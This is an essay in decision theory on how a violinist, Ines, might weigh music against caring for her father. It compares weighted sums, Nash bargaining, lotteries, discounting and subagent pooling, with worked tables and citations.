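Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation Within Lives*, thinks that Rawls and Nozick conceded too much. By stressing the separateness of persons, they left unchallenged Henry Sidgwick's view that a person's good is a simple sum over her life. Temkin finds addition often deeply implausible even within a single life. He discusses J. M. E. McTaggart's case of a life with hardly any consciousness and only slight pleasure, which few people would choose even though, if it lasted long enough, it would contain a greater total than a rich human life.

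Temkin also suspects that some philosophers have confused compensation with balancing. More music can compensate Ines for less care, in the sense that she is the one who receives it. But we can't conclude that the gain makes up for the loss just because both are hers.

These doubts are about adding up amounts of well-being. They suggest that Ines may care about the overall shape of her life, and might be willing to give up some of the total for a more balanced one. They don't count directly against Harsanyi's sum, whose utilities may already allow for diminishing returns, and they don't give music a claim against care.

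Even so, the equal-gains rule is a poor way to get a balanced life. Its (5.63, 5.63) is an average over a draw that leaves her with either (9, 3) or (0, 10). If she wants balance in the life she actually leads, she should compare sure options. The part-time teaching job at (4, 4) is the most even of those she has considered, but it gives her five fewer units of music than the residency and only one more unit of care. Someone who would accept that values balance very highly, and most people in her place would probably take the residency.

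Unlike her ends, Ines's father is a person and can be treated unfairly. If she has promised to look after him, or owes him help, that duty limits what she may do, whichever rule she uses for the rest. Giving care a bigger share is a bad substitute for such a duty. Under the equal-fractions rule, if an orchestra improves its offer and raises the tour's value for music from 10 to 12, care falls from 5.63 to 5.17, even though her duty to her father hasn't changed.

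## Compromise and consistent choice under risk

Nash's rule gives Ines a lottery between the residency and full-time care, and it ranks that lottery above both of the jobs. Whether such a preference makes sense depends on where the multiplication happens. Three formulas are easy to confuse:

- The sum of expected utilities adds a prospect's average value for music to its average value for care, here with equal weights.
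- The product of expected utilities multiplies the two averages. This is Nash's rule with equal powers, measured from (0, 0).
- The expected product multiplies music's utility by care's utility in each possible outcome, and only then takes the average.

The table applies them to five prospects. The last is a better version of the part-time teaching job, worth 4.9 to each end.

| Prospect | Expected utilities | Sum | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
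|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | (9, 3) | 12 | 27 | 27 |
| Full-time care | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Residency 5/7, full-time care 2/7 | (6.43, 5.00) | 11.4 | 32.1 | 19.3 |
| Coin toss between tour and full-time care | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Teaching | (4.9, 4.9) | 9.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Nash's rule breaks the independence axiom. It ranks the residency above full-time care, by 27 to 0. Suppose Ines replaces each option with a lottery that gives a 5/7 chance of the residency and a 2/7 chance of the original option. The first lottery is then the residency for certain, and the second is Nash's lottery. Independence requires her to prefer the first, but Nash's rule ranks the second higher, by 32.1 to 27.

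The expected product satisfies independence because it assigns one number to each outcome and averages those numbers. But it violates the Pareto condition. The coin toss has an expected score of 5 on each end, compared with 4.9 for teaching, yet its expected product is 0 because either result leaves one end with nothing.

Of these formulas, only the sum satisfies both conditions, and by Harsanyi's theorem any other formula that satisfies them must be a weighted sum. So if Ines wants to favour compromise for its own sake, she has to give up one of the conditions.

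The two product formulas rank sure options the same way, and both pick the residency from her three offers. They disagree only about lotteries, because Nash's rule rewards balance in the two ends' chances, while the expected product rewards balance in the resulting life. Both have the flaw of scoring the tour at 0, the same as a life with neither music nor care, so even Nash's rule fully respects the Pareto condition only among prospects that give both ends something.

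### Multiplicative utility

A milder version of the expected product avoids that flaw. Keeney and Raiffa's book, the source of the standard method for questioning an agent about weights, also covers agents for whom a sum doesn't fit. Suppose Ines's ranking of lotteries over music is the same whatever fixed amount of care she has, and her ranking of lotteries over care is the same whatever fixed amount of music she has. Then, apart from a constant,

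overall utility = *a* × music + *b* × care + *c* × music × care.

If *c* is positive, each end is worth more when she has the other. If *c* is zero, the formula is a weighted sum, and if *c* is negative, she mainly wants to be sure of getting one or the other.

The earlier example of music plus care plus a tenth of their product has this form. Under that formula, the two answers to Keeney and Raiffa's questions are each 1/3, and the product term accounts for the remaining third of the total. The formula also factorises, hence the name "multiplicative utility". It equals (10 + music) × (10 + care) ÷ 10, minus 10. Ines would therefore be maximising an expected product, but with each utility measured from −10 instead of 0. The lower she sets that starting point, the closer the formula comes to a sum.

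On this version, the coin toss between the tour and full-time care is worth 10. The original teaching job, at (4, 4), is worth 9.6 and ranks below the coin toss, while the better one, at (4.9, 4.9), is worth 12.2 and ranks above it. A sure job ranks above the coin toss if it gives each end more than about 4.14. On the pure expected product, even a job worth 0.01 to each end would rank above the coin toss, and it is hard to believe that anyone has such preferences.

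This still violates the Pareto condition, but only because each end's ranking leaves out whether Ines gets music and care together. If that matters to her, she can reasonably choose the teaching job even though it ranks lower on both ends.

### Preferring a coin toss to either prize

Giving up independence needs a different defence, and the best-known one is about fairness between people. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's use of the axiom for social choices. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government can give an indivisible good to either of two identical people and is indifferent about which of them gets it. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first person outright and tossing a coin. Many people think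 the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because he thought only a lottery put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against partiality.

None of this applies easily to Ines, because she can't be unfair to music. She might be unfair to her father, though, and a coin toss might answer a complaint from him that she never seriously considered staying. She might also toss a coin because she distrusts her own judgement and wants to avoid rationalising whatever she wants that week. That would be sensible, but it would give her no reason to think the lottery better than its best outcome.

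Harsanyi rejected Diamond's argument even for people. According to Epstein and Segal, he denied in 1975 that lotteries make an allocation fairer, and said an official lottery would be unnecessary anyway, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". In one of his examples, genetic engineers could reshuffle everybody's genes at random, and few people would think that morally better than leaving them alone.

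Epstein and Segal agree that a lottery nature has already held, such as the one over genes, can count as randomising. They reply that randomising helps only when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options and some people prefer each. A planner who remembers the first draw has no reason to hold a second. They give the same answer to the worry that someone with Diamond's preference would toss the coin for ever.

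They keep the Pareto condition and replace independence with two other axioms. One is a preference for randomising in cases like Diamond's, which contradicts independence. The other, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. It says that if two lotteries are equally good, giving the first a chance of 1/3 and the second 2/3 is exactly as good as the reverse. Together with continuity, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two ends treated alike, one such family is

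λ × (music² + care²) + 2 × music × care,

where music and care stand for expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 0 this ranks lotteries as Nash's product does. As λ approaches 1, it approaches the square of the sum, which gives the same ranking as the sum.

For two ends, Nash's rule with equal powers therefore satisfies Epstein and Segal's axioms as long as both ends get something, but Nash's rule with unequal powers does not. With a power of 2/3 on music, the tour and full-time care both score 0, yet a 2/3 chance of the tour, with full-time care otherwise, scores higher than a 1/3 chance. Epstein and Segal would say this contradicts the judgement that the tour and full-time care are equally good. With three ends, Nash's rule fails mixture symmetry even when the powers are equal.

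A mild preference for randomising might never affect what Ines does. At λ = 0.5, her best lottery gives the residency a 90 per cent chance. From λ = 0.6 upwards, she takes the residency for certain, although she would still rather toss a coin between the tour and full-time care than choose one herself. But any value of λ above 0 requires a common unit for music and care, and Nash's rule was attractive because it didn't require one.

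### Describing the outcomes more fully

John Broome replies to Diamond by keeping independence and changing the list of outcomes. If a fair draw matters, losing a fair draw is a different outcome from losing because an official preferred somebody else. Diamond's coin toss then leads to different outcomes from the direct allocation, so independence no longer implies that the two policies are equally good.

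This works for Ines if the coin would affect her life. She might feel less resentment about caring for her father if chance had sent her home, or less guilt about touring if chance had sent her on tour. She can include those effects in the columns for music and care, or in a new column if she wants them for their own sake, and then take a sum. If the only difference is that music "had its chance", she seems to add nothing to the description.

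Redescribing outcomes can also make almost any preferences consistent. When majority rule led Ines in a circle from Porto to Lyon to Graz and back, she could have said that taking Porto over Lyon was one outcome and taking Porto over Graz another. That would have removed the circle, but only because consistency would no longer have ruled anything out. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome concludes that some differences are too trivial to justify a preference, so rationality can't consist in coherence alone. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) disputes this and defends the moderate Humean view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes that the representation of a decision problem captures everything relevant.

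On either view, Ines has to settle what she cares about before she can apply the independence axiom. She may want some of each end in her life, which is a preference about outcomes and is consistent with the axiom. But if she wants each end to have had a good chance, her preference is about the lottery itself, and she would need to explain why the chance matters once she knows the result.

### Splitting a charity budget

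Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test Nash's rule on the case of James, who has a fixed sum to give and is torn between a moral theory that favours reducing poverty and one that favours animal welfare. On each theory, value rises in proportion to the money spent on the cause. If James maximises expected moral value, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied, in which case every division is equally good. Yet many donors in his position would compromise by splitting the money.

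Nash's rule seems to vindicate people who like to split their donations. If James measures gains from each theory's worst result, then under the rule he should divide the money in proportion to his credences. But the rule ranks a lottery for the whole sum just as highly, provided each cause's chance of winning equals the share it would have received. This is because the rule depends only on each theory's expected utility, which is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

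The expected product ranks an even split above the coin toss. If all the money is worth 10 to whichever theory favours its use, the split gives each theory 5 and scores 25, while the coin toss scores 0 because one theory always gets nothing. The expected product therefore fits the donors' intuition better than Nash's rule does, although both theories are indifferent between the plans. Maximising the sum of the theories' utilities can also fit the intuition if each cause has diminishing returns, because both theories then prefer the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt favour an explanation of this sort. They suspect that either value isn't proportional to money in the cases people have in mind or splitting isn't better.

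One possible defence of the coin is that if thousands of donors each tossed one, they would almost certainly split the money between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The defence is more tempting for Ines when the stakes are small. If she tosses a coin every Saturday to decide between playing and visiting, she will do plenty of both over a year. But she will choose between these three jobs only once, so the results can't average out.

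Greaves and Cotton-Barratt attribute the problem to a form of risk aversion. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's expected gain. A logarithm grows more slowly as gains rise, so the rule penalises prospects that do well on one theory and badly on another.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two theories, held with equal credence, and two equally likely states of the world. The first act is worth (2, 1) in one state and (1, 2) in the other. The second is worth (2, 1) in both. The first therefore has an expected utility of 1.5 on each theory, and the second has 2 on one and 1 on the other. Nash's rule ranks the first act higher. They give the Nash products as about 0.58 and 0.5, but these are the base-2 logarithms of the weighted products, 1.5 and about 1.41, so the ranking is the same. The sum and the expected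 product both rank the acts equally, because every outcome gives one theory 2 and the other 1.

Ines doesn't think either of her ends might be mistaken, so for her the logarithm has nothing to do with moral risk. It only serves to keep the two averages close together, and she has no obvious reason to care about averages that won't occur in any life she could lead.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant accepts that Nash's rule violates the independence axiom, and he rejects the axiom. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric average of several expected utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is Nash's product with unequal powers and fixed zero points. An agent that maximises a single expected utility is the special case in which one utility function has all the weight.

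Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and Alice about as well as Boston. They decide to take the job if it comes and otherwise to move to Atlanta. By independence, adding the same chance of California to both plans shouldn't reverse their preference for Boston. He thinks they are being fair, because Bob does so well if the job comes through that Alice should have her way if it doesn't.

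Ines's ends can produce the same reversal. Suppose she has agreed to tour if a grant is awarded, which has an 80 per cent chance, and must plan for the case where it isn't. Planning to take the residency gives expected utilities of (9.8, 0.6), with a product of 5.9. Planning full-time care gives (8, 2), with a product of 16, so under Nash's rule she should plan full-time care. If there were no chance of a grant, the same rule would rank the residency above full-time care, with products of 27 and 0.

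The usual objection is that such agents lose money. Once the California job has fallen through, somebody could offer the couple Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they stick to the plan they made before they knew whether the job would come through. Their preference is about what happens across all the possibilities, including those that didn't happen.

Some critics say that this describes a procedure, not a preference. A couple, a firm or a parliament may have good reasons, such as limited information or the need to keep everyone honest, to settle disputes by a rule that no single rational agent would follow. The critics object to calling the rule a kind of rationality, since it lacks properties that preferences ought to have. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob should be capable of preferences if the couple isn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that,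 strictly, Nash's rule only specifies what to choose from a given set. The independence axiom constrains preferences, so it has to be restated before the rule can violate it.

Another critic proposes that Bob compensate Alice if they end up in Boston, which could leave both better off than the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximise the sum. He used a large decision as his example because compensation might then be impossible. A third suggestion is to follow Broome again and count "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a separate outcome, so that an ordinary utility function can represent the couple's choices.

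The complaint about procedures is stronger for Ines than for the couple. Separate parties might need a lottery to reach an agreement. For example, one machine wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. If they merge into a machine that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, so the machine with the other goal won't agree to merge. They could instead toss a coin and then build a machine that pursues the winner's goal. The coin toss secures their agreement, and the new machine never has to prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. Ines doesn't need anyone's consent to combine her ends, so this reason for a lottery doesn't apply to her.

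### Logarithmic pooling

Recent work on agents made of parts also uses a product, but with a different meaning. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each subagent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. They define the subagent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, a choice based on how developers train neural networks. To combine subagents, they raise each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

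Logarithmic pooling multiplies probabilities outcome by outcome, not expected utilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of utilities, so the rule is closer to Harsanyi's than to Nash's.

Suppose one subagent gives the residency 90 per cent, the tour 9 and full-time care 1, and the other gives the residency 90, the tour 1 and full-time care 9. With equal weights, the pool gives the residency 93.75 per cent and the other jobs 3.125 each. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.358 under its own probabilities to −0.318 under the pool. If Ines averaged the probabilities instead, each subagent's expected utility would fall to −0.445.

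Lee and colleagues prove how far such mutual gains extend:

- With only two outcomes, no positive weights can make one of two subagents with different probabilities better off without making the other worse off.
- With three or more outcomes, and any number of subagents from two upwards, there are probabilities and weights for which every subagent strictly gains.
- Averaging the probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen subagent rule, can never make one better off without making another worse off.
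- Some sets of subagents are incompatible, in that at least one loses whatever positive weights they have.
- If a pool can be divided into subagents that all strictly gain, so can every pool sufficiently close to it.

The second result shows only that some pools benefit every member. The paper's abstract describes a pooling that strictly improves every member's welfare, which could suggest that pooling generally does this. Lee and colleagues also show that replacing a subagent with parts that pool to the same probabilities, and dividing its weight among them, leaves the overall pool unchanged, much as dividing a power between copies of an end does under Nash's rule. But a part can lose even when its subagent gains.

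The gains depend on the assumption that a subagent in sole control draws an outcome at random from its own probabilities, which doesn't suit final ends. Under this assumption, the first subagent above would choose full-time care one time in a hundred, even though it likes that job least. Joining a pool can help because it makes such accidents rarer or shifts more probability to the favourite. If Ines cared only about music, she would take the tour every time, and no pool could improve on that for music. Lee and colleagues present their model as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that its components correspond to identifiable parts of any trained network.

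## Reopening the compromise as decisions and time go on

Suppose Ines accepts Nash's lottery between the residency and full-time care for her father, and she draws care. The ensemble hasn't filled its post yet, so the residency is still open to her. Nash's rule depends only on her options and the disagreement point, and the draw has changed neither, so the rule selects the lottery again. It would do the same if she had drawn the residency, because the lottery has a higher product of gains than either option alone. If she reapplies the rule after every draw, she never starts the residency or full-time care.

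She might draw again only when the lottery sends her home. But then she would be sure to end up at the residency, and care would get 3 instead of the 5 that made the lottery a compromise.

### Keeping to the draw, or keeping to the weights

Ines could bind herself to the first result. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) builds this kind of commitment into its model of a machine that acts for two people. The machine can choose at random between two plans before it starts, but it makes the decision "once and for all". A programmer can make a machine keep to its choice, but Ines needs either a deadline after which the ensemble hires someone else or enough resolve to treat the matter as closed.

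Binding herself to the result wastes nothing, since full-time care is on the Pareto frontier and any change would mean less care. But it is hard to live with, because she would be giving up all her music over a draw, even though her own rule ranked another draw higher. She also has to say what the promise covers. She has good reason to think again if her father recovers, but if she may reopen the decision whenever circumstances change, she can usually find a change that lets her.

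Alternatively, she could bargain once to choose fixed weights and from then on maximise the sum weighted that way. The weights implied by Nash's solution make a unit of care worth 9/7 of a unit of music. At that ratio, the residency and full-time care tie, so once she has drawn full-time care she has no reason to draw again.

But she had no reason to draw in the first place. Peitler accepts randomising only to break ties between options that the main principles have already picked out. When a draw only breaks a tie, a 5/7 chance of the residency is no better than a 1/7 chance. A slight improvement to the residency would also end the tie. If the ensemble raises its value for music from 9 to 9.1, she takes it for certain and care gets 3. The fixed sum therefore keeps the exchange rate from the bargain but doesn't maintain the balance between the ends.

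The weights also depend on which options she had when she bargained. If she had started with only the tour and full-time care, she would have fixed the ratio at 1, and when the residency became available she would have taken it outright.

Peitler proposes a rule that never needs the coin. He requires that any option a rule selects when lotteries are unavailable also be among those it selects when they are available. Nash's rule fails this test because it picks the residency only when lotteries are unavailable. Peitler also assumes some standard axioms and requires that any mixture of two selected options be selected too. The only rule that satisfies all of these conditions is relative utilitarianism, with each end's 0 set at the disagreement point. It gives the residency a score of 1.2 and the other two jobs 1 each.

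Under that rule, the exchange rate still depends on the options available. If the tour's value for music rose to 14, the residency's score would drop to 0.94, and the tour and full-time care would tie, so Ines would have to choose between them.

### Agreeing early or late

The timing of a bargain can matter even if nobody reopens it. Suppose the ensemble has an even chance of getting funding for the residency. Without the funding, Ines can choose only between the tour and full-time care. She could settle on a plan for both cases now, or wait for the news and apply her rule then.

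| Rule | Plan now | Wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5.50, 5.50) | (5.71, 5.00) |
| Equal gains | (5.50, 5.50) | (5.31, 5.31) |
| Weighted sum, *r* = 1.1 | (4.50, 6.50) | (4.50, 6.50) |

If she waits under Nash's rule, she gets (6.43, 5.00) with funding and (5, 5) without it, which average (5.71, 5.00). If she plans now, she takes the residency whenever the funding comes through, and otherwise tours with a 20 per cent chance and goes home with an 80 per cent chance. Waiting is better for music but worse for care than planning now. With the weighted sum, she makes the same choices whether she waits or plans now.

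Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved how special the weighted sum is in this respect. He considered rules that select a point from every set of utilities that is convex and comprehensive. Convexity means that the set includes the results of lotteries, and comprehensiveness means that it includes any point that is worse for the parties than one already in it. His two theorems are:

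- If a rule satisfies Pareto optimality and linearity, it is utilitarian, meaning that it always selects a point with the highest weighted sum for one fixed set of weights. Linearity requires that planning before the news gives the same expected utilities as waiting.
- If a rule satisfies Pareto optimality, contraction consistency and concavity, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian. Concavity requires only that no party expect less from planning than from waiting.

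The equal-gains row shows why a second kind of rule meets the weaker condition. Planning changes the result, but it raises both ends from 5.31 to 5.50, so neither would gain from delay. Nash's rule fails even the weaker condition, because planning lowers music by about a fifth of a unit.

To be linear, a rule must break ties consistently as well as keep its weights fixed. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two parties, the linear rules that meet a weak Pareto condition are exactly the utilitarian ones with a form of "egalitarian tie-breaking". Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, keeps Nash's condition that the choice of utility units doesn't affect the outcome, but replaces contraction consistency with a weaker form of linearity, and again gets relative utilitarianism.

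A similar problem arises when offers arrive in stages. Suppose Ines first compromises between the tour and full-time care at (5, 5), then uses that as the disagreement point when the residency appears. Nash's rule then gives (5.71, 5.56), but it gives (6.43, 5.00) if she considers all three jobs at once. The equal-gains rule gives (5.63, 5.63) either way. Rachmilevitch combines a limited version of the requirement that stages not change the result with several standard axioms. Together they single out the rule that maximises the sum while leaving no party below its disagreement point. Replacing the only efficiency axiom among them with weak Pareto optimality admits just one more rule, equal gains.

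People who bargain with each other have a practical reason to want a rule that ignores timing, since otherwise one side will stall. Music can't stall, but Ines would still have to choose when to settle the compromise, and that choice would favour one end. Waiting is also wasteful under Nash's rule, because by planning now she could have had (5.71, 5.29), which is as good for music as waiting and better for care. She misses this outcome if she waits because the rule then implicitly values a unit of care at 9/7 units of music if the funding comes and 1 if it doesn't, whereas the ratio is 1 in both cases if she plans ahead. This is a strong argument for bargaining over a whole plan and using a single set of weights throughout, at least for the situations she can foresee.

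### Two decisions or one

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same problem when an agent makes two decisions at about the same time. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She is split equally between a total utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. In each cell, the first number is the utilitarian theory's utility and the second is the common-sense theory's.

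| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better, and where the money goes matters a great deal. Not killing matters a great deal on the common-sense theory, which slightly favours giving the money to the homeless.

If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, measuring from each theory's worst result, she tosses a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on each theory. If she treats the two decisions as one, the rule picks letting two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories and follows each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher.

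Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to treating all of an agent's decisions as one problem, because nobody can reason about everything at once. They conclude that a usable rule has to give much the same answers when she divides her life into smaller problems. No division is the natural one, so the answers should also agree across many different divisions. Nash's rule fails that test, sometimes badly. Suppose Ines has to choose between a routine rehearsal and being with her father during an operation. If she considers that choice by itself and gives her ends equal bargaining power, then under Nash's rule she should toss a coin.

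A fixed weighted sum avoids this if the issues are separable, meaning that how much an end gains on one question doesn't depend on the answer to the other. Jenny's issues are separable. Giving to reduce extinction risk gains 19 for the utilitarian theory and loses 1 for the common-sense theory, whatever she decides about the killing. Letting two die gains 19 for the common-sense theory and loses 1 for the utilitarian one, whatever she decides about giving. With any weights less lopsided than 19 to 1, she reaches (9, 9) whether she makes the decisions separately or together, provided she uses the same weights for both. If she rescaled the theories to equal ranges for each decision, she would face two ties.

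### Side payments

An agent can also enlarge a single decision by adding something to trade. In the post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange a token for a cent, and Bob can exchange one for $10 million. The Nash and equal-fractions rules give them 50 tokens each, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. Both could do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice a share of the money.

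The post argues that the mistake was to treat the ways of splitting the tokens as the only options. If each party values some good in proportion to its amount, and has enough of it to pay for any move between the original options, the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line. Under both the Nash and equal-fractions rules, Alice and Bob should then produce as much money as possible and split the surplus equally. A commenter objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. Another agreed that side payments are crucial, but thought it inaccurate to consider only comparable economic values, because people's utilities are private and can't be compared. The post's author replied that a well-designed auction can reveal what people are willing to pay.

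Ines may have overlooked trades like this. Suppose she had planned to spend her fee from the tour on a better violin, but could use it to hire a carer instead. Touring with her old violin might be worth 8 for music and 6 for care. Nash's rule would then choose that option for certain, with a product of 48, and so would a weighted sum with any ratio of weights between 1/3 and 2. She would no longer need the coin, and she could be much less precise about the weights.

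The money doesn't settle how Ines should compare her ends, though. When Alice accepts a price for a token, she reveals something about what it is worth to her. There is no separate person to accept a price for Ines's music, so Ines has to decide how much violin playing to give up for a given amount of care.

### Ends that discount the future differently

A fixed ratio is harder to keep if one end is discounted faster than the other. Suppose Ines can choose among the three jobs again every year, and the numbers in her table now measure one year of each job. A year's delay multiplies the value of music by 0.9 and the value of care by 0.5. If the two ends have equal weights today, then in today's total a unit of music five years from now counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a unit of care for 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so music in that year has about 19 times the weight of care.

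The weight she gives care relative to music falls from 1 this year to 0.56 next year and 0.31 the year after. Judged from today, her best plan is two years at the residency and then touring for good. But if she returns to equal weights every January, she will choose the residency every year. That may be a good life, but she would be foolish to spend the first two years preparing for the tour, since she will never join it.

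In another case, resetting the weights is much worse. Pitis describes an agent who chooses each day between work, worth 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and play, worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. The next day it adds up the values in the same way and plays again, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

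Pitis proves that no way of combining the ends avoids all such problems if the overall preference depends only on the agent's present situation. The theorem assumes that each end's preferences follow expected utility and are dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan for tomorrow that is preferable today is still preferable tomorrow. The overall preference must meet the same conditions and satisfy Pareto indifference. The method must also work for any such ends, including those with different discount factors, and every end must be able to affect the result. No method meets all these conditions if there are at least three plans, none of them a lottery over the other two.

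If two plans are equally good for music but not for care, any overall preference between them comes from care, so its strength must shrink at care's discount rate as the plans move further into the future. By the same reasoning, a preference between plans that are equally good for care but not for music must shrink at music's rate. The agent can discount at both rates only if they are equal, in which case a fixed weighted sum works.

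Pitis's solution is to let the agent's rewards, the numbers it tries to maximise step by step, depend on its history. At every step, the agent multiplies each end's weight by that end's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent works, as it planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each end.

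The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern everything afterwards. For Ines, care would dwindle to almost nothing because of a calculation she made years earlier. Pitis sees this as a good reason not to insist on perfect consistency over long periods, and suggests two compromises. An agent can reset the weights every so many steps, which in the example means one day of play at the start of each period. Or it can let its old weights fade gradually. Pitis tries this on an agent that comes to value only occasional play. With a slow fade, it plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day, and its plan is worth 3.163 on the first day out of a possible 3.200. If it ignores its old weights completely, its plan is worth only 2.635.

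Ines should first ask whether her ends really have different discount rates. Pitis leaves open whether one rate is correct for all of them, which would remove the impossibility. Her plans for care may count for less in five years only because her father may not be alive then. She can account for that in her probabilities without changing the weights, and if he is still alive, looking after him gets its full weight. It is harder to see why she should give later care less weight merely because she is impatient.

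### Subagents with different beliefs

Weights can also shift when the members of a committee disagree about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

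If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27, because each is confident that the cake will be the colour that goes to them. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can't achieve this. It splits the cake if the weights are fairly even, and gives it to the same person whatever the colour if they are very uneven.

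Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the robot does two things at every step. It judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that their original beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. If the cake turns out to be red, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and giving her all of it scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. The weights shift much as a scientist's confidence shifts towards the hypothesis that better predicted the data, but here they determine how much each person's interests count.

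The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. Like Ines's lottery, the arrangement also works only if nobody reopens it. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would much rather split it. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind depend on the parties' willingness to honour them after the outcomes of the bets are known.

When the beliefs are the same, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum. This is normal within one mind. Music and care have no beliefs of their own, and Ines uses one set of probabilities to judge how each job would serve them. Her forecasts might change with her mood, so that after a good concert she is sure the ensemble will keep her on, and after a visit home she is sure it won't. But she can compare the evidence for each and settle on one probability. Pitis makes a similar point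 about an agent that is better informed than the people it serves, and recommends reconciling the probabilities where possible.

The theorem could apply to one person if her subagents were lasting perspectives that had shared all their evidence and still disagreed. Even then, Ines would have an odd reason to change her life. If her hopeful side correctly predicted that the ensemble would renew her contract, music would gain weight against her father's care, though she wanted each as much as before.

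## Whether rationality fixes the rule or leaves the goal arbitrary

With the same two ends and the same three offers, Ines goes on tour if she gives care a quarter of music's weight, takes the residency if the weights are equal, and stays at home if care has twice the weight. Nash's rule gives her a lottery instead. It is tempting to conclude that whatever goal she ends up with is partly arbitrary. The argument goes like this:

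1. Ines's ends conflict, so she needs an overall ranking of her options, or at least a choice.
2. Structural rationality restricts the form of the ranking but not its settings, such as the weights, the powers or the disagreement point.
3. Different settings give her different goals.
4. Nothing in her ends selects the settings.
5. Her overall goal is therefore partly arbitrary.

Different settings of *r*, the weight on care divided by the weight on music, give different goals, even when they lead to the same choice. Ines takes the residency whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.2. But if she then got an offer worth 6 to each end, she would leave the residency for it only at *r* = 1.2.

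The differences can be small, though. Rachmilevitch considers the condition that each party gets at least the smaller of the two amounts that the Nash and equal-fractions solutions would give it. Any rule that meets this condition and selects a point on Ines's frontier gives her between 5.63 and 6.43 units of music.

### Whether Ines needs an overall ranking

Ines has to do something, but she could take any of the three jobs without deciding which is best. Her choice would then be arbitrary, but her goal would not, because she would want both music and care and have no exchange rate between them.

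*Why Not Subagents?* accepts that an agent who won't trade either of two toppings for the other may still have no better strategy available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that rationality requires preferences to be coherent across every situation. They think an agent can have preferences that are coherent only locally.

The difficulty comes with a series of choices. Suppose Ines leaves the tour, at (10, 0), for the residency, at (9, 3). A promoter then offers her a shabbier tour at (9.8, −0.2). She may accept it, because it is better than the residency for music and worse for care, but she would then have exchanged the original tour for one that is worse for both ends. She can avoid this without an exchange rate by refusing anything that is worse for both ends than an option she has already turned down.

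Under that policy, what she may choose depends on her history. She must refuse the shabbier tour if she once had the better one, but may accept it otherwise. She also can't delegate the decision without saying how much music to give up for how much care. If her manager were answering offers while she was away, "take anything that isn't worse for both" would be a useless instruction.

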